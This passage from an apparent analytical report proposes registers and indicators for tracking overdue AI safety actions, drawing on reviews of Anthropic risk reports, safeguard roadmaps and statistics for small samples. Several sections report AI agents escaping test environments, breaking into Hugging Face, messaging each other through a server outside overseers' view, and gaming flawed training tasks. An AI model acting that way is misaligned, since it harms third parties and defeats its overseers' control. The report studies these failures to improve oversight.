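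How much testers find depends as much on their access as on the hours they spend. Anthropic gave red teams from the US and UK governments direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attempt had come to being blocked and adjust the next one. It also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did. A developer that gives testers less access will probably receive fewer findings, and should not treat the lower count as an improvement.

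Reviewers' limited time can also cap the number of confirmed findings. In the internal monitoring that thezvi describes, automated filters select the most worrying activity and researchers then read about 50 records a week. If models misbehaved twice as often, the researchers might still confirm about as many cases, because they could not read more records. When a team works at its limit, the number of records waiting for review is a better warning than the number of confirmed findings.

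An incident count becomes more reliable when a wider search adds nothing to it. After finding a fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first scan had covered. It flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, had Claude review them, and found no other incidents as serious. Many of the added transcripts came from work unrelated to cybersecurity, so incidents shouldn't have been expected to rise in proportion. Still, the count of four is much more reliable than the earlier count of three.

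### Outside reviews as audits

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October 2026, is the nearest equivalent to a plant audit. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low for catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. But Jurkovic and colleagues had serious criticisms of the evidence. The table gives a safety action for each criticism. The actions and deadlines are suggestions, based on the next risk report being due by February 2027.

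| METR's criticism | Possible safety action | Deadline | Evidence for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence | Agree with METR on what further evidence would be enough | 30 days after the review | METR confirms the list in writing |
| Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk | Try the methods on models that a separate team has trained to misbehave | Before the next risk report | The separate team reports how many of the models the methods caught |
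| Examples withheld from the public suggested that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied | Repair each weakness or record a risk acceptance, then stage new tests | 90 days for critical weaknesses | Outsiders run the tests and see the results |
| The low risk came mainly from the models' limited abilities, and less from safeguards or alignment training | Set a level of ability at which the argument no longer holds | Before internal use of any more capable model | The approver checks each new model against that level |

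Anthropic had already done some of the work in the second row. According to its archive of old goals, it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It retired that goal on 19 October, the day before METR published its review. An unresolved outside criticism would be a good reason to put the unfinished part back in the register.

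METR had less power than an auditor normally has, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR said it changed only minor wording and some points of clarification and method, and none of its conclusions. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had deeper access and could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to remove material and whether any findings depended on that material.

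Such access may become normal. Anthropic (2026) has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and, in its safety roadmap, promises a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this. Embedding reviewers would help them find problems, but it doesn't commit the company to fixing any particular one.

METR's earlier reviews show what happens to criticisms over time, and they are an example of verified closure for a document, with a condition for reopening it. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. It published both reviews with a list of the differences, and said it would write another review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion.

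Rewriting a report is not always enough to resolve a reviewer's findings. For example, in its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development, relying heavily on a survey of 16 staff. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and poorly framed, and that its answers were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no" and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

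Those faults would take very different amounts of time to fix. Someone could correct the miscounted answer in an afternoon, while a larger survey might take a month and a new kind of evidence several months. If one entry called "respond to METR" covered them all, the quick correction could make the whole entry look nearly finished. METR considered Anthropic's planned changes, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

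By August, Anthropic's evidence had changed. According to thezvi, the new report included a test of whether models could diagnose problems that the company's staff had already solved. One model scored 62.8 percent, and the company thought a score of about 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The report also treated a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning, which partly addresses METR's point about partial automation.

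On 5 November, 181 days after publishing its first criticisms, METR still thought it plausible that the models had crossed the warning threshold. The dispute had moved from the quality of a survey to a more useful question about speed. A register should close the entries about the survey once the new evidence has replaced it, and open another about the threshold. This would show the progress made over the six months and keep the remaining disagreement on record after August.

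### Reports from people outside the company

Users and independent researchers discover many weaknesses by chance, and a developer can't record a finding it never receives. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting is much less developed for AI than for software. It proposes a standard report form, programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a system for passing reports to every company affected. The last proposal matters because an attack on one company's model often works on other companies' models.

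Anthropic's bounty for biological-weapons jailbreaks is narrow. As the company described it in February, participants sign a confidentiality agreement and may use their test accounts only on the eight questions provided. These limits make it easier to compare submissions and keep dangerous material private. However, someone who found a different kind of flaw would need another way to report it, and the confidentiality agreement could prevent participants from warning other developers.

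A standard form would also make it easier to calculate repair rates, for which developers publish very little usable data. The form would need the date of the report, the models affected, the severity, and the dates of the repair and the retest. If one flaw affected three companies, each would have its own entry and repair date, so an outsider could compare how long they took to fix it. This would be fairer than comparing their totals, which depend partly on how hard each company searches for flaws, because all three would have started with the same report.

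## Measuring postponed safeguard work

Safeguard projects can slip for months unnoticed because a protection that has not been built cannot fail a test. A red-team finding usually comes with a working attack, but a postponed security project may leave only a changed date on a plan, which people outside the company can rarely see. The main exception is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates and a log of changes, which the company has kept since February 2026.

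### Anthropic's dated goals

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the roadmap's goals are not commitments and that the company's supposed commitments are soft too, which leaves critics nothing firm to grade. This matters less for measuring delay, because a dated goal can be late even if it isn't binding.

The table combines the current Anthropic roadmap with the company's archive of former goals. It gives the position on 24 November 2026.

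| Goal | Original due date | Current or last due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Unchanged | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Unchanged | Finished by 2 April |
| Isolated-network study, first phase | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Marked complete 30 September, "broadly achieved" |
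| Policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | Unchanged | Declared complete 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Unchanged | Marked complete 30 September |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Unchanged | Retired 19 October, partly unfinished |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Finished 6 October, 87 days early |
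| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Unchanged | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
| Records and monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Unchanged | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Unchanged | Open, with two areas added in October |

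Anthropic moved only one due date in nine months, so the programme looks punctual when measured against current due dates. Some outcomes are harder to classify. The policy roadmap was due on 1 July, and on 8 July the company announced that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes that framework as a roadmap for governing increasingly capable systems, which fits the goal well. But the work may have been finished before Anthropic judged the goal met on 8 July. A register needs to record both when the work was finished and when the company announced that the goal was met, so that a late announcement isn't mistaken for late work.

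### The study that moved by 138 days

An isolated network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so an intruder has far fewer ways to reach the model weights stored on it. On 2 April, Anthropic set a target for studying what it would take to work on such a network. The first phase, due on 15 May, was a list of the components needed, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, the company postponed the deadline by 138 days, to 30 September.

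On 1 September 2026, then, the study was 109 days overdue by its original date. By its current date it was not overdue at all and had 29 days left. (For a time the roadmap also gave 15 September as the deadline, which Anthropic corrected in July as a typing error.)

Anthropic's main reason, given in the log, was that it had moved the people involved to its broad security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety than the study would. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. This second reason is weaker, because the study was supposed to help settle that question and Anthropic still planned to finish the first phase for that purpose.

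Some evidence suggests that the first reason was genuine. In early April Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic does not say that this effort displaced the study, but the timing and purpose match.

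Another developer might postpone the same study by 138 days because two engineers had left and nobody had replaced them. Its register would look identical, with one deferral and 109 days overdue on 1 September. A manager could tell from the register that the work was late, but would need other information to judge whether postponing it was sensible.

The best way to check a deferral is to look at the work that gained the staff. If that work was more valuable, it should visibly progress, so the entry should name the action that benefits and set a milestone for it before the deferred work's new due date. If both then slip, the developer is probably overstretched. Anthropic's choice is hard to check this way from outside because the goal that gained the staff is to complete, by July 2027, "a strong majority" of a list that the company has not published in full.

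A series of such decisions can also do harm even if each one is sound. Urgent repairs will often take priority over a study of a threat that is years away, and the study may then never happen. Anthropic had first allowed 43 days, so under the deferral procedure proposed earlier it could have extended the deadline only to 27 June, and then once more to 9 August. Such limits may be too strict for exploratory research, but Anthropic would have had to review its decision twice before September.

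The study's completion is also less clear than its status suggests. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it needed and begun putting some into production. This was more than the first phase required, but the wider project was also supposed to simulate physical security controls, which the company had not focused on "in favor of other work". A register should close the first phase and open a separate entry for the physical controls, with its own date.

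### A goal retired with work left over

Claude's Constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A related goal, due on 1 October, was to keep the public text up to date, check training data against it, assess models' behaviour, and thoroughly test the company's own arguments that its models are aligned. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective.

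Anthropic had kept the public text current and assessed its models. It had also tried the check on training data, but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping a check for that reason is reasonable, and a later rerun on a sample also found nothing. However, Anthropic had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended.

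The goal was overdue by both dates for 18 days, then disappeared from the list of current goals. Neither "finished" nor "missed" describes this result. If Anthropic had split the goal into four entries in a register, it could have closed two, recorded why it dropped the third, and kept the fourth open or turned it into a risk acceptance. With a single entry for the whole goal, an outsider can't judge whether Anthropic kept to its stated aim of not weakening goals merely because it can't meet them.

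An earlier change to the same goal delayed the deadline while keeping the 90-day limit. At first, Anthropic was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. From 10 July, the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If the company revised the text on 1 January and first deployed such a model on 1 May, the public version would have been due on 1 April under the old wording but on 30 July under the new. Anthropic called this a clarification, and there is a case for it, since a text matters less to the public when no deployed model has been trained on it. Still, changing the event a deadline is measured from should count as a deferral whenever it makes the work due later.

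### The goals due from 15 December

All five remaining goals were still open on 24 November. The first due, on 15 December, is a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic intends to draw on its own recent experience for the proposal. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had just begun giving a team from METR employee-like access in mid-October.

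Anthropic might decide that something it has already published meets one of the policy goals, as it did in July. Its chief executive has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). To avoid an argument in December, the register entry should state that the proposal must cover what the roadmap promises: how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

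The goal for 15 January is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal on the pace of AI development or by explaining why it decided not to. The two goals for 1 January are more demanding. One is a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, at first only possible cyberattacks on some of the company's products. The other is a central record of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It is easy to check whether the record covers all of this work if someone has listed the activities first. Otherwise the team could declare the record complete and later discover a system it had left out.

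### Late and altered plans at other developers

xAI missed a deadline of its own in 2025. In February it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version appeared on 20 August, about three months late. This delay is easy to measure because xAI had promised one document by one date. It matters more than a late progress report would, because until a developer has a framework in force, nobody can say which of its safeguards are due.

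Anthropic met a security deadline in 2025 after narrowing the requirement. Its policy called for a stricter security standard to protect the weights of more dangerous models. On 14 May, version 2.2 of the policy changed that standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, the company announced that the standard was in force for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have been right that few companies could stop such insiders. Even so, a register should flag any requirement that a developer relaxes shortly before it takes effect, and record the removed part as a deferral or a risk acceptance.

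OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to publish a comparable list of dated safeguard goals. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it published a long plan for improving security and monitoring after the incident described below. Most of the plan's security and monitoring items describe changes under way and give no target dates. An outsider could check in a year whether OpenAI had made a change, but not whether the change was late.

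### Postponing the model as well

Late safeguard work adds less danger if the developer also delays the model that the safeguards are meant to protect against. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and moved more than 100 technical staff to such projects. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

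Suppose a security improvement was due before pretraining began. Delaying pretraining to January gives staff six more weeks to finish it without exposing the new model's weights to theft. But in May, Anthropic postponed the isolated-network study while its models stayed in use. A register could list both changes as deferrals, so each entry should show whether the activity that creates the risk has stopped or continued.

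The delay would be easier to assess if Anthropic had published the conditions for starting in January. Without them, neither outsiders nor staff can tell whether the safeguards caught up or the six weeks ran out. The company has now moved many people into safety or security work at short notice twice in 2026. This shows that it will give up other work for safety, but the repetition may also mean that its permanent teams are too small.

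### Warnings before the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

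| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training get internet access they should not have, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity puts an internal server out of service |
| 5–6 July | Staff take the server offline, find that agents had gained administrator access, and close the known routes |
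| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the tests and links them to the break-in |

OpenAI does not describe postponing any repair with a due date, so a count of overdue actions would probably have shown nothing. But some of its staff knew of a serious warning 46 days before the break-in began. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been exchanging messages through the server, or how much that mattered. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have" prompted an earlier response, but its technical report says only that they "could have".

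The company's own account is also the only evidence for the late-May warning. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers only 26 June to 13 July.

A register could have helped if the team had entered what it saw in May. The safety action would have been to find out how the agent had reached the internet and close that route, with the deadline "before the next test of hacking ability". The action would have been overdue when a monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, giving the on-call staff a reason to stop the test. This assumes that somebody recognised in May that the behaviour was more than a curiosity, which is easier to see in hindsight.

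The restart on 7 July was a clearer mistake. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day. In red-team terms, the problem had been marked fixed, but the fix had not been verified. To verify it, OpenAI would have needed to let the same model try to get out again under supervision, and closed the issue only if the model failed.

OpenAI also did not use automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during these tests, although it did so during many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident. Extending them to hacking tests was an obvious safety action to schedule with a due date, but nothing in the company's account suggests that it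 had planned the work and then postponed it.

The test itself had a measurable defect. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed while looking for a way round them. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, though it is unclear when OpenAI learned of this. Counting the tasks that no model has solved, and checking each before the next run, would be an easy addition to the register.

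Since the incident, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the alert is false. A developer could report how often its staff meet this deadline, which would provide far more data than a handful of long projects.

### Missing checks and a real backlog at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that when the incidents began, neither the company nor its testing partner had realised that the test machines were connected to the internet. No fix was overdue, because no one had found the fault. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet connection beforehand, watching the tests as they ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed it sooner.

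The earliest incident in Anthropic's initial report took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found another from January. It began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and identified the first three cases by the next day. This speed suggests that anyone who had looked at the transcripts would have found the problem months earlier. As with the level transmitter at Texas City, a count of overdue work does not include work that nobody has scheduled.

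The security effort that probably displaced the isolated-network study did not close this gap either. Anthropic wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Finishing the study on time would not have prevented the incidents, because they happened in a partner's test environment and at least two of the four predate the deferral. But the reprioritisation shows the limits of moving staff to the most urgent work, since the company had not counted as urgent the evaluations in which its models were already breaking into other people's systems.

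Anthropic had one growing backlog that may have contributed. Its models learn partly by attempting practice tasks and earning rewards, and some of these tasks contain flaws that let a model cheat. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than it could repair them. In April, it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, and returned the flagged tasks to use only after repairing them.

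Anthropic suspected that the remaining flaws were partly responsible for the incidents, and tested this by training a model on 80 practice tasks known to allow cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed practice tasks can produce this kind of behaviour. It does not show that they caused the real incidents, because they made up a much smaller share of ordinary training.

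Anthropic's later analysis weakens part of the backlog explanation. The company found no single root cause for the models' motivated reasoning. The habit also did not become more common during training, which suggests that the practice tasks were not directly rewarding it. The models' recklessness in pursuing tasks fits the backlog explanation better.

A weekly count of flagged practice tasks awaiting repair would still have shown trouble by the spring, before at least some of the incidents. But it would have missed some of the worst cases, because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Those tasks left the queue and stayed in training unrepaired.

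## Calculating the indicators and reading them

A register holds more detail than most managers can read every week, so a developer has to reduce it to a few figures. Two figures from the same register can move in opposite directions, as they do in the invented register below. That register belongs to a developer with one model in public use and includes the biology classifier whose repair ran from May to July.

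| | 31 March | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Open actions | 40 | 80 |
| Overdue by current due date | 6 | 10 |
| Overdue by original due date | 8 | 16 |
| Critical actions overdue by current due date | 1 | 4 |
| Opened during the quarter | 24 | 60 |
| Closed during the quarter | 22 | 20 |
| Median age of open actions | 100 days | 33 days |
| Open for more than 120 days | 14 | 21 |

In June the developer ran a much larger red-team exercise than usual, which produced 36 findings. None was due before July, and all were still open on 30 June. Other sources produced 24 new actions, the same number as in the first quarter.

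### The share of actions overdue

The 2022 guide from CCPS has a simple formula for recommendations that come out of hazard analyses:

Share overdue = overdue recommendations ÷ total recommendations × 100

An AI developer can apply the measure to red-team findings or to all its safety actions together. The word "total" is ambiguous, however. If it means open actions, the overdue share fell from 15 percent (6 of 40) to 12.5 percent (10 of 80). The developer seems to be improving only because the June findings, which could not yet be overdue, enlarged the denominator. Without them, 10 of 44 open actions were overdue, or 23 percent.

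For action items in general, the guide allows two denominators: actions that are "active or open", and actions "currently due", meaning those with a due date of today or earlier. The second is best read as every action that fell due during the quarter or was already overdue when the quarter began, including those that staff then finished. If it covered only unfinished actions, the overdue share would, by definition, always be close to 100 percent.

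| Denominator | 31 March | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| All actions ever recorded | 6 of 100 (6%) | 10 of 160 (6%) |
| Open actions | 6 of 40 (15%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Open actions without the June findings | 6 of 40 (15%) | 10 of 44 (23%) |
| Actions due during the quarter or already overdue | 6 of 24 (25%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |

The last row best measures whether staff finish work on time, because new findings cannot affect it until they are due. The first row is the worst measure because its denominator grows for as long as the register exists, so the share can fall year after year while the same ten actions stay undone.

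All four rows use current due dates. By original due date, 8 of 40 open actions were overdue in March and 16 of 80 in June, or 20 percent both times. The difference between the overdue counts by original and current due date is the number of actions deferred past their first deadline, which rose from two to six. Seeing only one count can badly mislead a reader, as with Anthropic's postponed isolated-network study.

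### Tests finished on time

The guide's formula for inspections of safety-critical equipment works for recurring evaluations and safeguard tests:

Share on time = tests finished on time ÷ tests due in the period × 100

Tests that staff miss in one period carry forward into the next. In the invented register, ten tests were due in the first quarter and staff finished eight on time. The two missed tests joined ten new ones in the second quarter. Staff did the two old tests late, finished eight of the new ones on time and missed the other two.

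Without the carry-forward, the developer would report 80 percent in both quarters. With it, the second quarter's figure is 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. But the guide is inconsistent about the numerator. The formula uses inspections completed on time, while the instructions for calculating it use all inspections completed during the period. Under the instructions, the two carried-over tests would count as successes and the score would be 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. Missing two tests in the spring would then improve the developer's score, so carried-over tests should count only in the denominator.

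### Exposure time

A percentage of late actions doesn't show how long anyone was at risk. The IChemE Safety Centre makes this point about safety-critical equipment that is out of service, since a gap of one day presents a different risk from a gap of one month. The third CCPS formula measures the duration directly. It divides the time a plant is in production with a safety-critical item in a failed state by the total time in production. For an AI model, this becomes:

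Exposure share = days in use with a known critical defect unfixed ÷ days in use × 100

The invented developer had two such defects in the second quarter. On 15 April staff learned that outsiders could trick an AI agent into sending out passwords, and on 4 May the red team reported the attack on the biology classifier. Neither was fixed by 30 June. The password defect was open for 77 days of the quarter and the classifier defect for 58, counting the first and last days. The model was in use for all 91 days.

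The exposure time is 77 days, or 85 percent of the quarter, because the second defect was open only while the first was also open. Adding the two periods would give 135 days, which is longer than the quarter. The sum is still worth reporting on a separate line, since the exposure time would have been the same if the classifier had never failed.

The nuclear industry's trade body, NEI (2001), covers harder cases in its guidance on performance indicators for US reactors. It gives rules for counting the hours when a safety system is unavailable, and several of them also apply to AI models.

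The count of unavailable hours stops when the equipment returns to service, but if a later test shows that it still cannot do its job, the hours between its return and the test also count. The first repair to the invented classifier failed its retest, so the days from 18 to 20 June stay in the exposure time. The second repair passed, so exposure ends on 1 July, when that repair went into use, although the finding stays in the backlog until the retest is complete.

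NEI lets a plant treat some disabled systems as available if an operator can restore them promptly through simple steps that are virtually certain to succeed. The invented developer had put a second, slower classifier in place while it repaired the first. By a similar standard, the developer should stop counting exposure time under this temporary protection only if the second classifier has passed the test that the repair must pass. Otherwise, almost any temporary measure could justify stopping the count.

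Undiscovered defects are the hardest case because exposure time starts only at discovery. A developer that looks for defects less will therefore record less exposure time. For the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, exposure time would have covered only the days between discovery and repair.

Under NEI's guidance, plants counted the time a failure went undetected from the moment it happened, if investigators could establish that moment. Otherwise, plants had to estimate the undetected time as half the period since the last successful test, up to a limit of three years. If the last successful test was 24 months ago, the estimate is 12 months. Half is the average if the equipment was equally likely to fail on any day since that test. Plants reported this estimate in a comment and left it out of the calculation. A draft definition from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC,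 for a different index goes further and excludes all undetected time from unavailability.

An AI developer should report hidden time on a separate line from exposure time. It can often estimate hidden time more accurately than by halving. A safeguard is more likely to break when someone retrains the model, changes a setting or adds a product than on a day between such changes. The developer can therefore rerun the failed test on stored earlier versions to find the one where the defect first appeared. If that version came out in the previous quarter, the hidden days count toward that quarter, and the developer has to correct the figure it reported.

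### Ages, arrivals and closures

Median age is the age that half the open actions exceed. In the invented register it fell from 100 days to 33 because the June findings were all less than a month old, so the drop doesn't show that the team was catching up. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests sorting open changes to safety-critical equipment into age bands. Doing the same here shows how many older actions are still open, which the median does not.

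| Age of open action | 31 March | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 6 | 38 |
| 31–60 days | 6 | 10 |
| 61–90 days | 4 | 6 |
| 91–120 days | 10 | 5 |
| More than 120 days | 14 | 21 |

The oldest group grew by half, to 21 actions. Some of them may be long projects that are still on schedule, so age alone doesn't prove neglect, but someone should be able to explain why each one is still open.

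Comparing new actions with closed ones helps explain why the backlog doubled. Staff closed actions at nearly the same pace, 22 in the first quarter and 20 in the second, but new actions rose from 24 to 60 because the red team had searched harder. The growth therefore doesn't indicate carelessness.

The June findings create a problem for the next quarter, and the developer can forecast the size of the backlog from the register's due dates and the closure rate. Say that 30 of these findings fall due between July and September. With the ten actions already overdue, that makes 40 to finish by the end of September. At 20 closures a quarter, at least 20 will be overdue by then, even if nothing else falls due. The developer can see this in June and add staff, drop other work or restrict the model. This forecast does not depend on whether backlogs predict accidents.

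### The figure that should worry a reader

The most worrying change in the register is the rise in overdue critical actions from one to four.

| Severity | Overdue on 31 March | Overdue on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 4 |
| Serious | 2 | 3 |
| Minor | 3 | 3 |

Two of the four are the password and classifier defects, and the other two are late tests of the system that monitors AI agents. A late test has the same severity as the worst defect it could plausibly reveal. All four concern protections that people may be relying on at that moment. The June exercise cannot explain any of them, because none of its findings was due yet.

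The headline percentage could not have shown this, because an overdue action adds the same amount to it whether the work is a repair to the classifier or a correction to an error message. The IChemE Safety Centre chose an absolute number for major findings in safety audits so that the detail would not get lost in a percentage. With four critical actions, a manager can read the entries and does not need a statistic.

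Three separate counts, one for each severity, take up hardly more space than a single combined score and avoid arbitrary weights. If a developer gave, for example, ten points to a critical action, three to a serious one and one to a minor one, the score would rise from 19 to 52. That is the right direction, but ten late minor actions would count as much as a working attack on a biology classifier.

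The 16 actions overdue by original date come next. Six of them are not in the current-date count because someone approved a later deadline, which may have been sensible. The reader should ask why each was deferred and whether any of the six is critical. The 80 open actions are the least alarming figure, even though it changed most, because it mainly shows that the developer looked for problems.

Different questions need different figures:

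| Question | Figure to use | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Is a critical protection unreliable now? | Overdue critical actions, listed by name | When staff have rated a defect too low |
| Do staff finish work when it is due? | Overdue share of the actions that fell due | When deadlines are generous or easy to move |
| How long were people at risk? | Exposure time | When the developer finds its defects late |
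| Is old work being left behind? | Number of actions in the oldest age band | When long projects make up most of the band |
| Can the team keep up? | Arrivals and closures, side by side | When staff close many small actions and leave the large ones |

In the CCPS survey, the 41 companies with leading indicators each used between three and 28 of them. CCPS warned that too many measures make it harder for executives to understand the information and decide what to improve. Five figures and a sentence on how hard the red team searched that quarter should be enough for most developers.

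### What small numbers can support

The count of four overdue critical actions is complete, so it has no margin of error. Conclusions are uncertain when somebody uses a count to judge something wider, such as actions they have not seen or the developer's usual performance.

Take an outside reviewer who may look at only six actions from a large register and finds that none is overdue. If the true overdue rate is *r*, the chance that six randomly chosen actions are all on time is (1 − *r*)⁶. The highest rate that the result does not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

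Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

Six clean actions are therefore compatible with a true overdue rate of up to about 39 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula, with *n* in place of six, for medical trials where no patient has had a particular side effect. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows. With 10 clean actions it is 26 percent, and the reviewer needs 59 to bring it below 5 percent.

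The calculation assumes that someone drew the six actions at random, that each was equally likely to be overdue, and that one being late did not make another more likely to be late. The last assumption often fails because a single understaffed team may own many of the actions. If the developer chose which six to show, the calculation is worthless.

The sample must also be a small part of the register. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives less than 10 percent as an example, so a sample of six would need a register of more than 60 actions. For a smaller register, the reviewer can calculate the limit by counting combinations. If the six came from a register of 40, the limit would be 14 overdue actions, or 35 percent. If the six were the entire register, the reviewer would know that no actions were overdue and would not need an estimate.

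A common shortcut puts the upper limit at 3 divided by *n*. For six actions that gives 50 percent, which is too high, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples above 30. It also advises asking how thorough the search was before being reassured by a zero. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly says that steady zeros in tests of safety equipment should lead to a review of the testing methods.

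Its rule of thumb for the size of an audit sample is one more than the square root of the total. For the invented register in June, that means about ten of the 80 actions. If all ten were on time, as many as 19 of the 80 could still be overdue. The rule is a reasonable guide to how much a busy auditor can check, but a sample of that size is not enough to show that a register is in good order.

The usual error bars are misleading for small samples because they rely on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. For zero out of six, they give a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals are unreliable in small AI evaluations, while Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval work well. In the main comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), one standard interval that should have contained the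 true value 95 percent of the time did so only 72 percent of the time with 15 yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval contained it 96 percent of the time.

For the invented register, the Wilson interval runs from 7 to 29 percent in March and from 7 to 22 percent in June. These intervals are valid only if each quarter's open actions are a random sample of how the developer handles its work, which is doubtful because the June findings were unlike the rest. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the fall from 15 to 12.5 percent would be no evidence of improvement even if the denominator had been sound.

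The rise in overdue critical actions from one to four could also be due to chance. If nothing had changed and each of the five actions was equally likely to fall on either date, four or more would fall on the second about 19 percent of the time. A manager therefore can't conclude from these numbers alone that the developer is getting worse, but the developer still has four critical actions to finish, whatever caused them.

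An upper limit is also a poor planning figure. If the developer had 200 actions due next year and planned around the reviewer's 39 percent, it would expect 78 to be late. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution may backfire when people use upper limits in later decisions. Here, the developer could move dozens of staff away from better work.

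A best estimate depends on which rates seemed likely before the sample. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely, six clean actions give an estimate of 12.5 percent, or 25 late actions. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point that assumes no prior knowledge, gives 7 percent, or about 14 late actions. Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge instead, which for this developer would include its own past record.

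### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the developer sets an alarm to go off if two or more critical actions are overdue on the day of a release. A release on 31 March would not have set it off, but one on 30 June would have. How worried should the developer be by that alarm?

The answer depends on three numbers, all invented here because nobody has measured them for AI. Serious incidents follow 10 percent of releases. The alarm sounds before 60 percent of the releases that lead to an incident, and before 20 percent of those that don't. For 1,000 releases, this gives:

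| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident follows | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No serious incident | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

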